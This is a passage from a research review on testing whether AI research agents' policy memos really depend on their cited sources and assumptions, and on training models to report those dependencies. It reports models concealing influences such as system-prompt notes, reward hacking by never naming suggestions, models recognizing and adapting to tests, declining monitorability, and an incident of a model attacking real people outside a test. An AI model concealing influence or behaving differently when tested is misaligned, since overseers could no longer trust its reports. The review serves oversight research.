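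Han and colleagues provide a little evidence on more debatable questions. Faithfulness averaged 70.2% on legal decisions and 58.0% on judging whether a research paper was acceptable, compared with 28.1% on math and 24.2% on writing code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily continue from an argument it is given when several positions are defensible. The same may be true of policy advice, but it could also mean that models are easier to mislead there. The tasks were also short and had a fixed set of answers.

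None of these studies tested citations directly. The planting tests suggest that a citation can be decorative even when its source is not, because models sometimes attach citations to matching words. A decorative citation can still be accurate. If S8 correctly reports what happened at the three companies, an official can use it to check the memo's account of those audits, find the original data, or brief a colleague. But the official should not count S8 as a reason the system relied on.

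## Limits for long strategic documents

A deep research agent asked for a national strategy on AI oversight might write 80 pages with 60 sources and 20 assumptions. A tester can still remove source S7 or contradict assumption A1, but each result is harder to interpret than it was for the short memo. No published study appears to have tried such a test on a whole policy, security or strategy report, so the evidence comes from related work on research papers, long documents and the errors of research agents.

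### Too many combinations

A document with 60 sources and 20 assumptions allows 80 single edits, 3,160 pairs of edits, and 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) subsets. At 25 runs per condition, which is enough to find only the largest effects, testing the single edits takes 2,000 reports and testing the pairs takes 79,000. Pairs matter because two sources can carry the same data, so removing only one may not change the recommendation. If three sources carry the same data, the tester has to find the right triple among 82,160.

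Some methods can test single edits with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* proves that the number of model calls needed to estimate the effect of each individual deletion can depend on the accuracy required and not on the length of the input. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the calls. The method partly suppresses many pieces of the input at once, then estimates the effect of fully deleting each one from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It therefore needs access to the model's internals, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. It also scores a fixed output, so it cannot show what would happen if an edit led an agent to search for something else, and it does not search for redundant pairs.

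### Conclusions that rest on accumulated evidence

Suppose that 20 of the 60 sources support option A equally strongly. The system recommends option A in 90% of runs with all 20 and in 50% with none. If each source adds the same amount to the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the shares are:

| Supporting sources present | Share of runs recommending option A |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 19 | 89% |
| 10 | 75% |
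| 0 | 50% |

Removing any one source lowers the share by about one percentage point, and detecting that would take roughly 14,000 runs per condition. In a test of ordinary size, each of the 20 sources would seem to have no effect, although together they account for a difference of 40 points. A well-supported conclusion should withstand the loss of any one source, so this result is not a fault in the system.

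Research papers are easier to test this way than strategic documents. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treat a paper as a hierarchy in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings. They assume that every element is necessary, so breaking one link makes the paper unsound. A strategy rarely has that structure, because its reasons support the recommendation cumulatively.

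Long documents also often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* examined questions about long reports, papers and slides, and looked for copies of the facts needed to answer them. It found copies for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, but for only 4% of questions about tutorial slides. When a copy was available, between 41% and 56% of the models' correct answers stayed correct when the main location of a fact was hidden, but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. Each of the four models had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough. A strategy with an executive summary, chapter summaries and appendices probably resembles a financial report more than a set of slides.

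### Edits that contradict the rest of the document

In the short memo, a tester who changed A1 had to correct a few lines in the notes and outline. In the long strategy, a budget table, a hiring timeline, a chapter on training and the date of the first audits could also depend on a six-month staffing time. Missing one of these leaves a contradiction, but rewriting all of them makes the edit so large that the tester can no longer attribute its effect to one assumption.

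Dycke and Gurevych faced this problem when they edited whole papers. They had a language model change one element of the argument and carry the change through the text, which took an average of 2.6 separate edits per paper. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% were minimal. The edits changed figure captions and the surrounding text but left the figures themselves unchanged. That was acceptable for reviewers that read only text, but an agent that reads charts could still find the old result.

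They could also accept some inconsistency. They wanted a paper whose claims no longer matched its results, since a good reviewer should notice the mismatch. A test of dependence instead needs consistent material that supports a different conclusion, which is harder to produce for a long document.

### Reruns that produce a different report

Edited and unedited reports can be difficult to compare chapter by chapter, because a chapter or source in one report may have no counterpart in the next even when nothing has been edited. In the ten identical runs by Pykälä and Kaski, the typical pair of reports shared only four of 678 combinations of a name and a supporting web address.

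A report's conclusion may vary less between runs than the findings behind it. When Zhai and colleagues made only an agent's first step random, runs disagreed more about findings (0.76 to 0.85, where 0 means all runs agree) than about answers (0.37 to 0.59). This is a reason to score only the recommendation, even though that leaves most of an 80-page report unscored.

Freezing the outline would make the reports easier to compare, but it would also hold fixed something that the edit should be able to change. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a study of how research agents plan their reports, observes that the initial outline can substantially influence the later research and the quality of the result. For example, if the outline has a chapter called "Preparing for early audits", part of the question is already decided.

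### Assumptions and values without a source

A strategy may recommend audits now based on the value judgement that one missed incident is worse than several unnecessary audits. None of the 60 sources contains that judgement. The tester can instruct the system to weigh the two errors equally and rerun it. If the recommendation changes, the system can follow a stated value, but the original report may have relied on a different one. The test would still help an official with different values by showing what the system would advise under those values.

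Unstated assumptions are harder to find in a long report because they can enter before the research begins. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes one open-source system, MS-Agent, whose main agent writes its plan before any web search. Any assumptions in that plan come from the model or the request, so editing the sources will not remove them.

### No agreed size for the right change

Suppose that correcting the incident data lowers the share of reports recommending option A from 90% to 70%. An expert might agree that the share should fall but have no basis for saying whether a 20-point drop is too small or too large. Dycke and Gurevych predict only the direction of change. They expect reviews of a damaged paper to be more negative and to focus more on soundness.

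Scientific claims sometimes allow a firmer standard. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses criteria fixed in advance to decide how a changed assumption affects a published claim. The claim may change directly, for example by losing statistical significance, or it may need a narrower interpretation or stay the same. A numerical difference alone does not count as important. A recommendation such as "Require audits now" has no significance threshold, so the tester has to set one, such as a majority of runs moving to option B. Asking several experts for a range before the test would at least show how much they disagree.

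### Tests on whole research papers

Dycke and Gurevych's study is the closest to a full-length counterfactual test. They took 133 papers from leading conferences on AI and language processing and made 391 versions with damaged reasoning, using three kinds of edit:

| Part edited | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Overstates what the conclusions support, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause | A model that beat certain earlier systems now beats all existing ones |
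| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | A 5% gain in accuracy is joined by an "even greater" gain of 7% |
| Result | Reverses or weakens a result that a conclusion needs | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

The controls were 540 versions with harmless changes. These changes switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language errors, or rearranged the layout. The two sets of versions had similar amounts of text changed.

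Twelve automatic reviewers then wrote reviews of the originals and the edited versions. Some were general models with a simple prompt, while others used several cooperating agents or had extra training on real reviews. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many comments concerned soundness, what share were positive, and the overall score. No reviewer responded significantly more to damaged reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures.

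To check that their measures could detect a good reviewer, they also simulated one by paraphrasing the original reviews, adding a comment about the planted flaw and lowering the score. This simulated reviewer differed significantly on all three measures. Its average response to the flaws was 1.70 standard deviations of the response to harmless edits, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

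The result is good evidence that the reviews barely changed on average, but weaker evidence that the reviewers never noticed a flaw. Even after harmless edits, only 27% to 57% of the points in a pair of reviews overlapped, and this much variation could hide an occasional relevant comment.

Those models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are now old, and newer ones do much better at naming planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted four kinds of error into papers from eight fields. On the 24 papers used for the strongest models, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system that reads one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. Pooling the comments of six models raised the figure to 83.3%. However, more comments give a system more chances to find an error, and Nguyen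 and colleagues did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

Progress is less clear on purely logical errors. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested reviewers on the logical errors from Dycke and Gurevych's work. Their own reviewer, a small model trained to keep a log of claims and open questions, identified 27% of the errors, and the best alternative identified 21%. The gap between 27% and 71.6% probably reflects differences in both the kinds of error and the strength of the models, since Fang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5.

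The 2025 study therefore does not show that current models cannot detect faulty reasoning in long texts. But an agent writing a strategy, unlike a reviewer, usually isn't told to look for errors. Zhu and colleagues found that models able to recognize a false document when asked to check it could still adopt its conclusion during a long research task.

### The nearest work on policy and security reports

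Several studies come close to a direct test on strategic reports, but they don't change the evidence and then generate the recommendations again. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, evaluate recommendations that models write from the conclusions of reports. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, study reports on cybersecurity alerts. They built a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, and it includes whether a report explicitly states its assumptions and constraints. They test whether a model can grade such reports as an experienced analyst would, and don't study how the reports are written.

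*GroundWork* (2026), a tool for mapping arguments, includes an example that would suit a counterfactual test. An analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years, and which assumptions support the answer. The analyst compares two competing answers using five public assessments, including reports by government agencies and RAND. The documents support the general conclusion that the country is exposed, but no stable conclusion about whether it can close the gap in time. The example maps the argument but does not take the natural next step of contradicting each assumption and rerunning the analysis.

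Jensen and colleagues did test strategic choices directly, but with short scenarios and listed options.

### Where long reports lose track of their evidence

Two studies of research agents help explain why an edit's effect is hard to follow through a long run. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces unsupported or badly cited sentences in a final report back through the notes that agents passed to each other. At each stage, a model checks whether the sentence follows from what that agent received and whether the citations were preserved. If the sentence passes both checks, the search moves back to the agent that supplied the information.

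In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. The figure was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that the agent's material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate because the study covered 20 research tasks and the tracing method's labels exactly matched human labels in 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

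These are errors of support and citation, not bad recommendations. Still, they are a reason to start with the writing step, where much of the link between a report and its sources breaks. They also show a limitation of tests that edit only cited sources. If the main agent based a claim on an uncited note or made it up, changing the source named in the report may not affect the claim.

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which an agent accepts a conclusion before it has enough evidence. An accepted conclusion counts as a "premature commitment" if evidence the agent collects later invalidates it. This happened to 31.7% of commitments for a standard GPT-4o agent, and to 46.4% when the agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs.

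The DeepRewind system records which claims, assumptions, plans and draft passages depend on each other. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a second model estimates how far the conclusion would narrow the alternatives, how much conflicting information it would push aside and how hard it would be to undo. The system blocks risky conclusions. If strong evidence later contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it and whatever depended on it, but keeps findings that have other support.

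DeepRewind reduced the two rates to 13.1% and 20.2%. Part of that improvement comes from the design, because the system withdraws conclusions by the same criterion that Abaskohi and colleagues use to count failures. Its reports also recovered more of the findings in the reference answers, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models, which is better evidence of improvement. The two rates come from an old model and do not measure how many invalidated conclusions reached the final report.

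Because an agent can commit to a conclusion early, a source's effect can depend on when the agent reads it. If the agent has already settled on early audits, reversing the findings of a survey it reads in the eighth round of searching may have little effect, although the same survey could have changed the recommendation in the first round. Later sources can also have more effect than earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents were most influential just before the agent wrote its report. A long run has many points at which the agent could read a source, and testing each source at each point would multiply the number of conditions again.

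Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check DeepRewind's predictions directly, because no benchmark records how an agent's beliefs should change after a given commitment. For the same reason, a tester cannot say how much a strategy's advice should change when a source or assumption is altered.

### Partial remedies

Testing intermediate conclusions can reduce the number of pairs to test. For a strategy with eight chapters and ten sources or assumptions in each, the tester checks how each item affects its chapter's conclusion, then how each chapter's conclusion affects the recommendation. There are 360 pairs of items within chapters and 28 pairs of chapter conclusions, for a total of 388, compared with 3,160 pairs among all 80 items. If editing a source has an effect of 0.40 on its chapter's conclusion, and reversing that conclusion has an effect of 0.50 on the recommendation,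 the source's effect on the recommendation should be about 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

That multiplication works only if the source doesn't affect the recommendation in any other way. A survey cited in the chapter on public opinion may also affect the chapter on costs, and this method would miss both that effect and any redundancy between chapters. Results for one stage may also fail to predict results for the whole report. In AI-Q, the agents that write research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences but caused only 14.8% of the errors in final reports. The main agent made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences and caused most of the final errors. So a few tests of the whole report are still necessary.

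Testers can deal better with accumulated evidence by editing sources in groups, removing all the sources for one claim or correcting the same fact everywhere it appears. *One Fact, Many Places* tried this with software that searched for copies of a fact. Hiding the copies it found produced 78% of the extra effect of hiding every copy annotators had identified. Hiding every passage containing the relevant keywords worked at least as well, but it removed three times as much of the document, so the tester would know less about what had caused the change.

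A group edit cannot show which source the system used. If S2 and S5 contain the same data, a tester who removes one or both will get the same results whether the system used S2 or S5. A group edit can also hide influence when items in the group push the recommendation in opposite directions. A tester could find a single influential source among the 80 items in about seven rounds by removing half the items, then half of the half that mattered, and so on. This search can fail in the first round if each half contains a copy of the same data, because removing either half leaves a copy in the other.

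Testing only the claims that separate the top two options saves more work. Background evidence, such as the growth in AI use, can be tested last. If 12 of the 80 items favor one option over the other, the tester has 12 single edits and 66 pairs of edits to test. But this takes the top two options for granted. Both may depend on a government being able to inspect a developer's systems meaningfully. If it can't, a third option might be better, but the tester would have dropped that assumption because it does not separate the top two. A person also has to choose the 12 items, and readers are not good at spotting which statements influenced a model. Testing a random sample of the other 68 would provide some protection.

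The last remedy is to have the system write a decision memo of two or three pages and test that instead of the full document. With eight sources and a few assumptions, the earlier procedures become practical again. Even in a short text, though, a model may miss a small change. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a research proposal of about 1,050 words, one with a planted flaw that typically changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose the sounder version in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers had removed the easiest pairs and estimate that 14% of the rest were invalid, so the score understates what the model can do. But the task was simpler than noticing a change while writing advice, because the model had both versions side by side and did not have to say where the flaw was.

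A memo may also rest on different reasons from the strategy it summarizes. If the system writes the memo from the finished strategy, editing a source won't change the memo unless the tester also regenerates the strategy. If it writes the memo directly from selected sources, the test is valid for the memo but provides little evidence about the other 77 pages. The second arrangement seems better if the official agrees to base the decision on the memo and use the long report only for reference, because the test then covers the document the official acts on. It still doesn't test the choice of those eight sources from the original 60.

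## Asking or training a model to report what its conclusions depend on

Testing the eight sources and four stated assumptions of the audit memo can take 1,652 reports. If the system could end the memo with a true statement of what its recommendation depended on, most of those reruns would be unnecessary. The statement would also help an official who has only the finished memo and cannot rerun the system. Current models write these statements badly. Training improves the statements, but a model trained on a test may pass it without reporting honestly.

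### How accurately current models report influence

Zhou and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". They checked these lines with their removal test, which runs the question four more times without the information. Information also counts as non-influential if the model never adopted the answer it suggested. The exact thresholds matter little, since every gain from training held under a stricter rule that required the answer to come back in none or all of the four reruns.

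The score gives equal weight to the two kinds of error:

**Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential items that the statement names + share of non-influential items that it leaves out)**

A model that names everything, names nothing or guesses scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models answered 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. They scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Six of them show the range:

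| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models hardly ever disclosed that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini credited the user almost regardless of whether the suggestion had changed its answer. At least 98.9% of responses contained a readable disclosure line, and the models rarely disclosed the influence anywhere else, so formatting does not explain the results.

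A more precise request did not help much. Zhou and colleagues told three open models to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. On the main test questions, Qwen3-8B named 22% of influential suggestions, and Qwen3-14B named 97% of them but also 46% of those that were not influential. An official who adds a similar instruction to a request for a memo should not rely on the result.

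### Training on the results of removal

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses removal tests to correct a model's own statements:

1. The model answers a question with some supplied information and writes its statement.
2. Software runs the question four times without the information and labels the information influential or non-influential.
3. Software replaces the statement with one that matches the label and leaves the reasoning and answer alone. If the information was influential, the new statement names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it.
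4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The training covered four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools, and answers from another AI system. It needed no human labels. These are the scores on user suggestions:

| Model | Test set (105 questions), before and after | Larger set (1,708 questions), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 |
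| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.79 |

The larger set gives the fairer comparison with the frontier models, which answered the same questions and scored at most 0.66. It also includes a kind of misconception question that was absent from training.

The gain depends on correct labels. In a shuffled-label control, where each training example received the statement that belonged to another example, Qwen3-8B learned the format but scored 0.50. When the model was trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning rather than its final answer, it scored 0.74 on its reasoning and 0.50 on its answer. A model can therefore acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer the user sees.

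A much simpler rule, which names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, also scores well (0.76 to 0.89), because a model rarely arrives at a wrong suggested answer by itself. But this rule only reports agreement, which a user can already see. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, it scores 0.50 by construction, while the three main trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82 on the test set and 0.69 to 0.75 on the larger one. The models' lower scores here are the relevant ones for the audit memo, since most sources a memo cites agree with its recommendation.

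Training on one kind of information can make reports about other kinds worse. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. In a separate check, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had influenced its answer. It had apparently learned to choose between "your suggested answer" and "none". Training on all four kinds improved reports about all four, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds the model had not trained on, such as a user's claim to be a professor.

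The effect of the training did not carry over to notes in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's request. When such a note contained a wrong answer, the trained Qwen3-8B almost always repeated it, but credited the note in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. If the system prompt of a company's memo-writing service included a note that its clients favor early regulation, the model could base its recommendation on that note without mentioning it in its statement of what the recommendation depends on.

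### Using a statement to choose what to rerun

When few sources are influential, even an accurate model can name many that are not. On the test set, the trained Qwen3-8B missed 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly named 14% of the others. At those rates, if 6 of a strategy's 60 sources were influential, the model would name about 5 of those 6 and 8 of the other 54. Fewer than half of the 13 named sources would be influential, so the list would be a poor account of what the strategy depends on. It would be more useful as a shortlist, because the 47 sources left out would include only about one influential source. A tester could do reruns for the 13 named sources and a random sample of the rest.

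The real error rates may well be higher. The three main trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.79 when a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. None of the experiments included anything like a long strategy.

Zhou and colleagues also had annotators examine 100 of the trained Qwen3-8B's mistakes. In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model would usually have given the same answer anyway, although it had stated the opposite. In 32 of the 50 omissions, it presented an answer it had been given as its own knowledge. When asked without a suggestion which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing.

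Redundancy between sources causes an error that better training on the same labels would not fix. Removing S2 or S5 alone leaves the recommendation unchanged, so both are labeled non-influential. A model that had learned these labels perfectly would report that the memo relied on neither, although removing both reverses the recommendation in many runs. Correct labels would require reruns with combinations of sources removed, which takes a lot of compute even in training. For high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues advise using statements alongside reruns, not in place of them.

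### Training the reasoning

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations help somewhat in predicting what it will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model so that the reasoning it writes before its answer helps more. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question, and the training rewards reasoning that improves this prediction.

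The only change in the main experiments is the removal of a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Good reasoning attributes the answer to the cue if, and only if, the cue changed it. If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

The method does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and never cited the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong but wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. It again answered no, so the answer did not improve, but a reader can now see that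 it came from the user's opinion.

Hase and Potts score the simulator by combining how often it detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids a false alarm:

**Score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)**

The reported gain with cues was about 35 points, ranging from 31 to 48 points on individual question sets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training lowered the model's accuracy by one or two points on most tasks. Prompting also helped, especially when the prompt described the test to the model, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points on Qwen3-235B.

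The gain was only about 2 points on more general changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. On two of four question sets, a simulator that saw only the model's answer improved as well, so even that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning.

Cues against an answer were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that supported an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues that an option was wrong. Contradicting A1 or reversing S7 gives the system evidence against option A, so a model trained only on supportive cues might still fail to report the influence of such an edit. (These cues relied on words like "incorrect", and difficulty with negation may explain part of the result.)

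Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, apply a similar reward to explanations that a model writes after answering. They insert a word into a question, as in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and reward the model for mentioning the word only if it changed the answer. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Models trained only to say yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer learned to detect its influence, but still left that influence out of their explanations.

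Training a model to give correct answers does not reliably teach it to report what those answers depend on. Such training did not improve citations in the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it often raised the faithfulness of explanations by less than 0.01 or lowered it. Training on specially constructed explanations raised faithfulness in most settings.

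### Training on edited evidence

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses edited evidence to improve a model's answers instead of its reports of what they depend on. The system has three parts built on the same language model. A Proposer writes altered versions of a case and explains what each change should do. A Verifier checks whether the altered versions are plausible, and a Solver reads them and answers the original case again. Only the Proposer is trained, so the Solver does not learn to follow changed evidence.

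In one medical case, the Solver noted signs of severe acidosis and estimated an 85% chance that the patient would die. A proposed alternative was that the acidosis might have come from a reversible metabolic problem instead of shock. The Solver then lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived. On this task, training the Proposer on about 3,000 examples worked nearly as well as training the Solver directly on 41,886.

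Han, Wang and colleagues explain why a changed answer is a bad thing to reward:

**Change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of correct answers spoiled**

Rewarding a system for any change to its answers rewards both corrections and new errors. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the system may have corrected 5% of answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30% and spoiled 25%. The training therefore includes cases in which the Solver should keep its answer and cases in which the Proposer should suggest no edit. But the reward also uses known correct answers, which do not exist for a question like whether to require audits now. A developer who trained a memo-writing system this way would have to use experts' predictions about each edit instead, and the system would learn the experts' mistakes too.

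### When passing the test becomes the goal

| Way to pass | What researchers have observed | What is still only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Change the advice whenever a source changes | Early failures in Han, Wang and colleagues' system led them to reject changed answers as a sufficient goal | Memo-writing systems would learn to overreact to edits |
| Cite or explain less | Explanations became shorter, and one model almost never named a suggestion | Systems would drop useful citations from memos |
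| Name only safe dependencies | Models left out kinds of information that their training had not covered | Models would choose to hide embarrassing influences |
| Recognize edited documents | Models often suspect a test during safety evaluations | Models would treat edited sources differently from real ones |

A system that changed its advice after every edit would do very well on edits that should change the advice, but it would also switch to option B after a paraphrase of S7, even though the meaning had not changed.

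Cheah and colleagues found that their trained models wrote shorter explanations, particularly when the explanations left out the inserted word. The researchers call this a "risk-averse" strategy, since a short explanation is less likely to mention the wrong thing. They also checked whether the models were copying large parts of the question to guarantee that they mentioned the inserted word, and found no sign of it.

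Zhou and colleagues saw a more extreme version when they tried the same reward on Qwen3-8B. About 79% of the model's answers during training did not depend on the suggestion, so a model that never named a suggestion would earn about 79% of the reward. The model named influential suggestions only 2% to 5% of the time throughout training. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 79%, which suggests that it was adopting fewer wrong suggestions. Ignoring a suggestion also earns the reward, because the model then has nothing to report. Resisting bad suggestions is good, but the model had not learned to report the ones it followed. Zhou and colleagues left out parts of the original method, including its balance of influential and non-influential cases, so this is not evidence that the original method fails.

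A memo-writing system could do something similar by citing only S2 and S5. A tester would find no decorative sources, but the official would lose six documents that might have helped check the advice.

It is harder to establish that a model is deliberately naming only safe dependencies, because it could also omit the others unintentionally. A model might credit the incident data and leave out a commercial preference in its system prompt. Zhou and colleagues observed omissions that look more like gaps in training than deliberate selection, but they warn that a developer could use the same labels to train a model to conceal influence.

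Reruns are harder to game than statements. A model can write a false statement, but if its recommendation changes reliably when A1 changes, then it did respond to A1. To mislead the tester, it would have to recognize the test and respond to A1 differently than it does in ordinary use.

### Models that suspect a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt accordingly. Apollo, which tests models for deception, reports that this ability increasingly affects tests that rely only on a model's outputs.

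The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make monitoring AI systems possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This could also make it harder for testers to tell from a model's reasoning whether it suspected a test.

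A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic looked for a link by examining the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audits, a second model acting as judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed behavior or by how much.

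All these results come from safety evaluations, where a model may face an obvious temptation to misbehave. A request for a policy memo looks much more ordinary, so models may be less likely to identify it as a test. But an edited source can contain clues that it is one, such as a survey result that contradicts what the model learned in training.

If the model infers that the memo is a test, the results could be distorted in either direction. It might treat the reversed S7 as fake and ignore it, so the test would understate how much a real change in expert opinion would matter. Or it might infer that testers want to see a reaction and switch to option B too readily. The matched control removes this distortion only if it is equally likely to look like a test, and a paraphrase of S7 probably looks more natural than a reversal.

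Models can also be wrong about what is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. By analogy, a system might dismiss a genuine but surprising survey as planted, and the official would get worse advice even though no one was testing the system.

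As a partial check, the tester can show a fresh copy of the model the original and edited versions of S7, in random order, and ask which one was altered. If it picks the edited version much more than half the time, the edit needs work. The tester can also search the system's reasoning for remarks about tests or fake documents. Finding none would be weak reassurance, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

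### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard is to reserve some kinds of edit for testing. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others. On the six others, their method scored 81%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward leveled off at about 67% and lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187. The difference might have gone unnoticed without the separate cues. A developer training a memo-writing system could train on removed sources and changed values, then test on narrowed findings and contradicted assumptions.

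The results depend heavily on what is held out. Six new cues of the same general type are a fairly easy test, and the weak results on cues against an answer show that success can be narrow. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between cues and more general changes to a question. Cheah and colleagues found that training on inserted words gave Llama-3.1-8B a correlation of only 0.18 on user opinions, and Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer.

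Held-out tests also become less informative with repeated use. If a developer tries ten versions of a system and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is no longer independent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a small case of this, since they chose DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by screening several untrained open models on the test set. They therefore consider its results on the other question sets cleaner. An outside tester can help by writing new edits and keeping them private.

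Control edits that should not change the recommendation help identify a system that reacts to every edit. If half the edits should change the recommendation and half should not, a system that always or never changes it is right only half the time. Cheah and colleagues likewise balanced their training examples so that a model could not earn a high reward by always or never mentioning the inserted word. But balanced training does not guarantee accurate reports about a long document in which few sources matter. Experts may also disagree about which edits should leave the recommendation unchanged.

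The controls need to be as varied as the other edits. If every control is a paraphrase, a system can learn to ignore rewording and react to any changed number. Better controls include edits to a number that has no bearing on the choice, such as the year S3 counted AI users.

A tester could avoid doctoring text by using two real versions of a document, such as two editions of the same survey or a report before and after its publisher corrected an error. The model then has less reason to suspect a test. But two editions of a survey usually differ in more than the main result, so the tester cannot tell which difference changed the recommendation. The model may also have seen both versions in training.

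Suitable natural material may be scarce as well. Zhou and colleagues tried an existing collection of retrieved documents containing misinformation, but the misinformation influenced the answer in only 5 to 8 of its 46 questions, too few to score. At that rate, finding 100 influential cases would take roughly 600 to 900 questions. For the audit memo, a tester might find one or two good pairs, which could be used to check the artificial edits. If a real correction to the incident data moves the recommendation about as much as an invented one of the same size, that is some evidence that the system treats the edited documents as real.
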